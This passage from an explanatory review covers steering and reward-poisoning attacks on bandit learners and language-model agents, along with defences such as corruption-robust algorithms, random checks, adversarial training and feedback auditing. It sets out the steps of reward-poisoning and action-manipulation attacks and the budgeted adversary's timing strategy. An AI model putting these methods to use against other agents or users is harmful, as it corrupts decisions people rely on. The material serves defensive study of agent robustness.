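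| Payoffs shown as a table | Shaper's average fell from 3.96 to 3.50 | Direct, in the prisoner's dilemma | Harder |
| Reasoning model in place of a standard one | Larger losses to a lying assistant | Direct, in a trivia game | Easier |
| Training on bandit games | Average reward rose from 0.79 to as much as 1.05; choices of the leading arm rose from 65% to as much as 97% | Indirect | Easier |
| Reasoning, fixed rewards | More directed and less random exploration | Indirect | Unclear |
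| Reasoning, drifting rewards | Lower regret, but no effective directed exploration | Indirect | Little protection |
| Reasoning, pressure through argument | Eight of nine models more consistent than GPT-4o | Indirect for rewards | Unclear, possibly easier |
| Meaningful option names | Regret from near 0 to near 1, depending on the name | Indirect | Easier if the name favours the target, otherwise harder |
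| Negative rewards | More exploration | Indirect | Harder, unless the adversary can choose where they fall |
| Instruction to explore | More options tried | Indirect | Harder |
| Automatic prompt search | Lower regret | Indirect | Unclear |
| Instruction to switch after a failure | Large gains for two of four tool-using agents | Indirect | Easier when feedback is noisy |
| Tools described as complementary | More tool groups used per turn | Indirect | Harder if the agent sees every outcome |

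## Defences against corrupted rewards and what they guarantee

None of the training and design choices covered so far has been proven to limit steering. Researchers have proven guarantees for bandit algorithms in a related problem, where an attacker falsifies some of the rewards an agent sees. Most of these guarantees limit how much reward the agent loses. They protect only partly against steering, because the adversary in the bandit task can steer an agent that loses almost no reward.

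### How an attacker poisons a standard bandit algorithm

Reward poisoning means altering the rewards a learner observes so that it learns what the attacker wants. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, analysed an attacker who intercepts the reward for each arm a bandit algorithm chooses, subtracts any amount, and passes the result to the algorithm. The attacker wants the algorithm to keep choosing a target arm that is worse than the best one, but doesn't know the arms' average rewards in advance.

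One of the algorithms they attacked, epsilon-greedy, picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. In the usual version, ε shrinks over time. The attack follows two rules:

1. If the algorithm picks the target arm, leave the reward alone.
2. If it picks another arm, subtract just enough to push that arm's average below the target's average by a safety margin.

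The target then always has the highest average, so the algorithm picks another arm only when it explores.

Jun and colleagues count the attack as successful if the algorithm chooses the target on *T* − o(*T*) of *T* trials, so the share of other choices shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The total amount subtracted grows only with the logarithm of *T*, because the attacker lowers rewards only on exploratory visits to other arms. With two arms and an ε of 1/*t* on trial *t*, a task ten times as long adds only about 1.15 of these visits. On each one, the attacker subtracts roughly the gap between the two arms' average rewards, plus the margin. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a far larger total change, since the attacker would have to alter almost every trial.

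In one simulation of 10,000 trials, epsilon-greedy chose the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The researchers also attacked the UCB rule, which adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. In 10 million trials, UCB chose the better arm only twice under attack. Much of the total change to the rewards came near the beginning, when a large subtraction made the better arm look bad for a long time.

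Later attacks need smaller changes to the rewards or work on more kinds of systems. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack whose total change to the rewards grows with the square root of log *T*. Going from 10,000 trials to 100 million doubles log *T* but raises its square root by only 41 percent. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) also covers systems that learn in batches, where the attacker alters the stored rewards before the next update.

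### False rewards and badly timed rewards

A poisoned reward is false, as when the planet held gold but the agent's history shows none. Because a true reward exists behind each false one, a defence can try to recover it or limit the damage. But in the bandit task the agent's history is accurate, so a defence has nothing to recover. Jun and colleagues draw the same distinction, writing that when an adversary generates the rewards, the learner still observes a real reward and still aims to maximise it.

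The budgeted adversary is also more restricted than Jun and colleagues' attacker. It can only place gold or withhold it, within its budget, whereas their attacker can subtract any amount from a reward. Jun and colleagues note that rewards with fixed limits or only a few possible values would need a new analysis.

Both attacks nevertheless exploit an agent's habit of rarely choosing the other arm. The poisoner then needs to falsify only a few rewards, and the budgeted adversary has many trials on which to hide real ones.

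### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

Most algorithms that withstand poisoning come with a limit on losses that depends on how much the attacker changes the rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures this as *C*, the sum over all trials of the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward on each trial. If rewards are 0 or 1, *C* is the number of trials on which the attacker changes at least one arm's reward.

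One defence builds on active arm elimination, an algorithm that tries all arms in turn and estimates each arm's average reward. Each estimate has a margin of error of about √(log *T* / *n*), where *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that arm. When two arms' estimates differ by more than their combined margins, the algorithm permanently drops the arm with the lower estimate. An attacker who falsifies the early rewards can therefore make it eliminate the best arm.

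A simple defence adds *C*/*n* to the margin of error around each arm's average reward, where *C* is the most the attacker can change the rewards in total and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that arm. If *C* is 50 and the algorithm has tried an arm 100 times, the attacker can have moved that arm's average by at most 0.5, so adding 0.5 to the margin covers the attack. But the algorithm must know *C*, and the wider margin slows its learning even when nobody attacks.

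Lykouris and colleagues avoid both problems by running several copies of the algorithm. A random draw picks one copy to make the choice on each trial, and only that copy learns from the result. The first copy gets at least half of the trials, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The attacker has to fix the alterations before the draw, so a copy that chooses on one trial in 128 receives on average only 1/128 of the corruption, which is less than one altered reward if *C* is 100. When a slower copy (one picked less often) drops an arm, all faster copies drop it too, so the more reliable copies gradually correct the faster ones.

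This protection works only in long tasks. The copy that chooses once in 128 trials on average would choose about 78 times in 10,000 trials, but less than once in the 100-trial bandit task.

Corruption can still add to regret under this method, by at most *KC*/Δ for each arm other than the best, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *K* is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the bound on this added regret to *KC* for all arms combined. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and a *C* of 50, the bound falls from 1,000 to 100.

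The BARBAR algorithm works in periods, each about four times as long as the last. At the end of each period, it estimates how far each arm lags behind the best one, using only that period's results. In the next period, it tries an arm less often the further behind that arm seems, but it never drops an arm completely. A burst of false rewards can therefore distort its estimates for a while but not permanently.

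*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) proves a bound in which the regret added by corruption grows only with the square root of *C*, so quadrupling the corruption roughly doubles the added regret. Some attacks must add more regret than this. Lykouris and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with the usual low regret on uncorrupted rewards, there is a corrupted problem where it has a fixed probability of suffering regret proportional to *C*.

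Another kind of guarantee depends on a limit to the size of each alteration rather than the total. For Q-learning agents, Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues derived a threshold for this size, below which poisoning must eventually fail. In a bandit task, the threshold is half the gap between the best arm and the next. If one planet has gold on 75 percent of trials and the other on 25 percent, the threshold is 0.25. Changing gold to nothing alters a reward by 1, so this guarantee wouldn't cover it. The researchers suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, but the threshold is zero when two options are equally good.

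### Why low regret does not prevent steering

The budgeted adversary never falsifies a reward, so *C* is strictly zero. One could instead treat its schedule as a corrupted version of the honest task, in which each planet has gold on a random quarter of trials. The schedule worked through earlier would then differ from random draws on about 62 of 100 trials. With two arms, *KC* would be about 125, which is too high a limit to rule anything out because no agent could lose more than 100 rewards in the task.

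A better regret bound would not help either, because with equal budgets, an agent that always chooses the target has no regret and so satisfies any regret guarantee.

The same is true of algorithms that make no assumption about where rewards come from. One of them, Exp3, guarantees regret of about √(*KT*) against any adversary, or around 14 for two arms and 100 trials. This guarantee helps when the adversary tries to keep an agent on a poor option. In the earlier example with 5 rewards on the target and 45 on the other planet, the stuck agent's regret of 40 is far above 14. A regret guarantee can therefore limit how much worse a manipulator's preferred option may be, but it doesn't stop the manipulator from steering the agent between equally good options.

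### The price of choosing at random

An agent that chooses by coin toss on every trial cannot be steered, because rewards have no effect on its choices. It visits the target about 50 times in 100 trials. Against this adversary, it expects to find half of each planet's 25 rewards, or 25 in total, so it is fully protected and still collects as many rewards on average as an agent that always stays on one planet.

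Choosing by coin toss loses many rewards when one planet is better. If one planet gives gold on 75 percent of trials and the other on 25 percent, the coin-tossing agent collects about 50 rewards per 100 trials, instead of the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet.

An operator can also compromise by making the agent pick at random on a fixed share of trials and letting it choose freely on the rest. The middle two columns of the table describe the attacked task. The last column assumes that in honest play, the agent always picks the better planet when it chooses freely.

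| Share of random trials | Highest possible target rate | Gold found on the other planet, at least | Rewards in honest play (75/25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 75 |
| 10% | 95% | 1.25 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5 | 70 |
| 50% | 75% | 6.25 | 62.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5 | 50 |

All figures are averages. For each percentage point the defence takes off the highest possible target rate, the agent loses half a reward in honest play. A random share of 10 percent would help GPT-4 little, because it already chose the target on only 93 percent of trials under attack. But the random visits may protect the agent more than the table shows, because finding gold on the other planet can also change what it does on the trials where it chooses freely.

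Several of the formal defences amount to choosing at random when the task is short or the evidence is poor. BARBAR, for example, starts by choosing among all arms with equal probability. With two arms, 100 trials and a 5 percent chance of failure, the published constants make this opening period more than 15,000 trials long, so the algorithm would choose at random for the entire bandit task. Smaller constants would shorten this period, but the proof would no longer apply.

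Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a defence that assumes the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, which leaves the attacker's target behaviour ahead of its closest alternatives by an exact margin. The agent works out which true rewards could have produced the rewards it sees, and picks the behaviour that does best in the worst of these cases. For a single choice between two options with a known margin, the method gives each a probability of one half. The agent could lose a lot by favouring the target if the alternative is really much better, and a little by favouring the alternative if the attacker barely changed the rewards.

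In longer tasks with many situations, the method can do better than a coin toss. But it assumes that the attacker falsifies rewards by the smallest amount that achieves its goal, and the budgeted adversary doesn't falsify any rewards.

### Training a small transformer against its attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a decision-pretrained transformer to cope with poisoned histories instead of designing an algorithm by hand. This type of network reads a record of actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. Like the language model agents, it adapts only through the record, and its weights stay fixed while it plays.

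The network uses the same architecture as GPT-2, an early language model, but it is not a language model. The researchers trained it from scratch on this kind of task, not on text. For the bandit tests, it has four layers and only tens of thousands of weights.

In the bandit games, the network chooses among five arms for 500 trials, and each arm has an average reward between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a fixed amount to add to or subtract from each arm's rewards, and the network sees the altered reward on a random 40 percent of trials. A penalty in training discourages shifts with a total size above 3. The attack aims to reduce the network's true reward, without favouring any particular arm.

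After ordinary training on honest games, the researchers trained both sides together:

1. They created 200 games, each with its own attacker.
2. The network played every game with the poisoned rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted each attacker to lower the network's true income.
4. The network learned to predict the truly best arm from the poisoned record. An oracle, a source that knows the right answers, supplied the labels.
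5. They repeated this for 20 rounds.

For comparison, attackers were trained against the original transformer, UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest value. The comparison also included versions of both algorithms designed to resist corruption. The table shows regret measured in true rewards. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

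| | Attack trained against this method | Random shifts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB, tuned | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The trained transformer lost much less than any other method to attacks aimed at it, even though the attackers came from a separate training run. It had no advantage when the shifts were random, and it did slightly worse than the original transformer when nobody attacked.

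The two algorithms designed to resist corruption did little better than the ordinary ones, and only after tuning. Robust Thompson sampling did much worse when it was set up according to the published advice. With 10 percent of trials poisoned and its setting matched to the known level of corruption, its regret was above 90, compared with about 28 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Without an attack, its regret was 84, compared with 9. The researchers did not test the methods of Lykouris and colleagues, and they remark that such theoretical algorithms usually come without working implementations or experiments.

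The transformer succeeds partly because it has learned what rewards look like in honest games. Suppose an arm has a true average reward of 0.9, and the attacker subtracts 3 from some of its rewards. Over all trials, the arm's average appears to be −0.3, lower than that of any honest arm. But the individual rewards fall into two groups, one near 0.9 and the other near −2.1. A network that has played many of these games can learn to disregard the low group, since an honest arm almost never gives rewards that low. Sasnauskas and colleagues likewise argue that implausible corruption is ineffective against a network familiar with the range of tasks.

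### Adaptive attackers and larger environments

The attackers in the table apply the same shifts throughout a game. Other attackers were transformers trained to adapt to what the victim had done so far. Against these, the regret of the transformer trained on fixed shifts rose from 22.8 to 88.1, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90.2. A transformer trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1. Without an attack, its regret was 21.3 instead of 13.8, although the runs varied widely.

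Adversarial training therefore protected the network mainly against the kind of attacker used in training. The network generalised better to stronger attacks of that kind than to other kinds. After training with a maximum shift of 1, its regret was 28.5 against shifts of up to 3 and 34.9 against shifts of up to 5.

The approach also worked outside simple bandits. In a bandit with ten actions described by shared features, the trained transformer's regret under attack was 2.5, compared with 70.3 for the original and 37.5 for a robust algorithm. In a five-by-five grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the trained transformer scored 242 points under an attack aimed at it, while the original scored 144 under its own attacker. Natural policy gradient, a standard learning method, scored 229 but first needed 100 practice episodes in each grid. Without an attack, the trained transformer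 scored 267, about an eighth less than the original's 307.

In a three-dimensional world, the network had to find the correct one of four coloured boxes using small images. Under attack, it earned 105 points, while PPO, a standard method, earned 84. Without an attack, PPO earned more, with 124 points to the network's 113.

The main practical limitation is the need for an oracle that labels the best choice. A user who already knows the best supplier for every order has little need for an agent to find it, although simulated tasks could provide such labels. Wrong labels also weaken the defence: replacing 30 percent of the correct labels in the five-armed bandit with the second-best arm raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

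Three features of this training would also have to change before it could address the bandit attack on language models. The attackers would have to steer choices toward a target arm instead of trying to reduce income. The labels would have to mark something other than the best planet, because neither is better when both hold 25 rewards. And the network could no longer recognise tampering by odd values, because every entry in the history would be an ordinary find or empty visit. Sasnauskas and colleagues mention language model agents as a reason to study such defences, but their experiments don't include any.

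### Letting an algorithm choose

An operator could let a bandit algorithm make the repeated choice and use the language model for the rest of the job, such as writing the orders. This removes the influence of attractive option names and lets the operator set exactly how often the algorithm explores.

Researchers have attacked bandit algorithms many times in simulation, and the common ones are not safe. Jun and colleagues used false rewards to control which arms epsilon-greedy and UCB chose, and Dezfouli and colleagues' budgeted adversary got a Q-learning program to choose the target option on 73 percent of trials. UCB's choices are fully predictable, and Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which arm a learner will pick next can corrupt the best arm's reward whenever the learner is about to try it.

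Letting an algorithm choose therefore helps only if it includes enough randomness, which brings the losses shown in the table above. To ensure that no supplier gets more than 75 percent of orders on average, an operator could place half of them at random. A fixed quota would have the same effect without any learning.

### Re-checking neglected options

A program can also make the agent revisit options it has stopped choosing. Among the methods with a proof, BARBAR is the closest to this idea because it keeps trying every arm in each period. Its proof covers false rewards in long tasks, but not real rewards whose timing an adversary chooses.

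The timing of the checks matters more than their number. If the agent visits Y on every tenth trial, the adversary can leave Y empty on those ten trials and still place all 25 rewards on the other 90. If the agent instead checks Y with a 10 percent chance on each trial, it makes as many checks on average, but the adversary can't tell which trials to avoid. The agent then finds 2.5 of Y's rewards on average and has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. In an honest task where Y gives a reward on 25 percent of trials and the other planet on 75 percent, the agent loses about five rewards per 100 trials by making these checks.

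The program should keep the results of the random checks separate from those of the agent's other visits. The adversary can influence when the agent chooses to visit a planet, but not when the program sends it there at random, so the random checks give a fair estimate of how often each planet holds gold. The slow copies in Lykouris and colleagues' method rely on the same principle.

But ten checks give only a rough estimate. If Y has gold on a quarter of trials, ten checks will find none in about one task in eighteen, even without an adversary. In a longer task, the estimate would be good enough to show that the two planets are about equally good. The operator would still have to decide what to do with it, since a language model that sees one more find on Y may stay on X.

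### Checking the feedback independently

An operator can protect against false rewards by checking the agent's history against a separate record, such as bank statements or delivery receipts. Jun and colleagues describe two weak points in large systems: the step that matches each reward to the action that earned it, and the transfer of the combined records to the part that learns. The check would expose changes made at either point.

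Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, show that an attacker can also steer UCB to a target arm by secretly changing which arm it pulls, with a number of changes that grows only as log *T*. Their defence requires knowing an upper limit on that number in advance. A record of the arm actually pulled would reveal each change directly.

Confirming each reward would not expose the budgeted adversary, because every entry in the agent's history is true. The operator would have to look for suspicious timing or find out what reward the other option would have given. Lykouris and colleagues describe bandit algorithms that look for suspicious timing. They start by assuming fixed chances of reward, test whether the results fit that assumption, and switch to a more cautious algorithm if they don't. A long run of early rewards on one planet might trigger such a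 test, but an adversary that knew the test could space its rewards more evenly and accept a lower target rate. The cautious algorithm would again guarantee only low regret.

Seeing both outcomes is more informative because, as with parallel tool calls, it would reveal that the two planets are equally good. A purchasing department can sometimes do this by requesting quotes from every supplier or placing small test orders through another account. It can't see results that depend on an order it never placed, such as whether a rejected supplier would have delivered on time.
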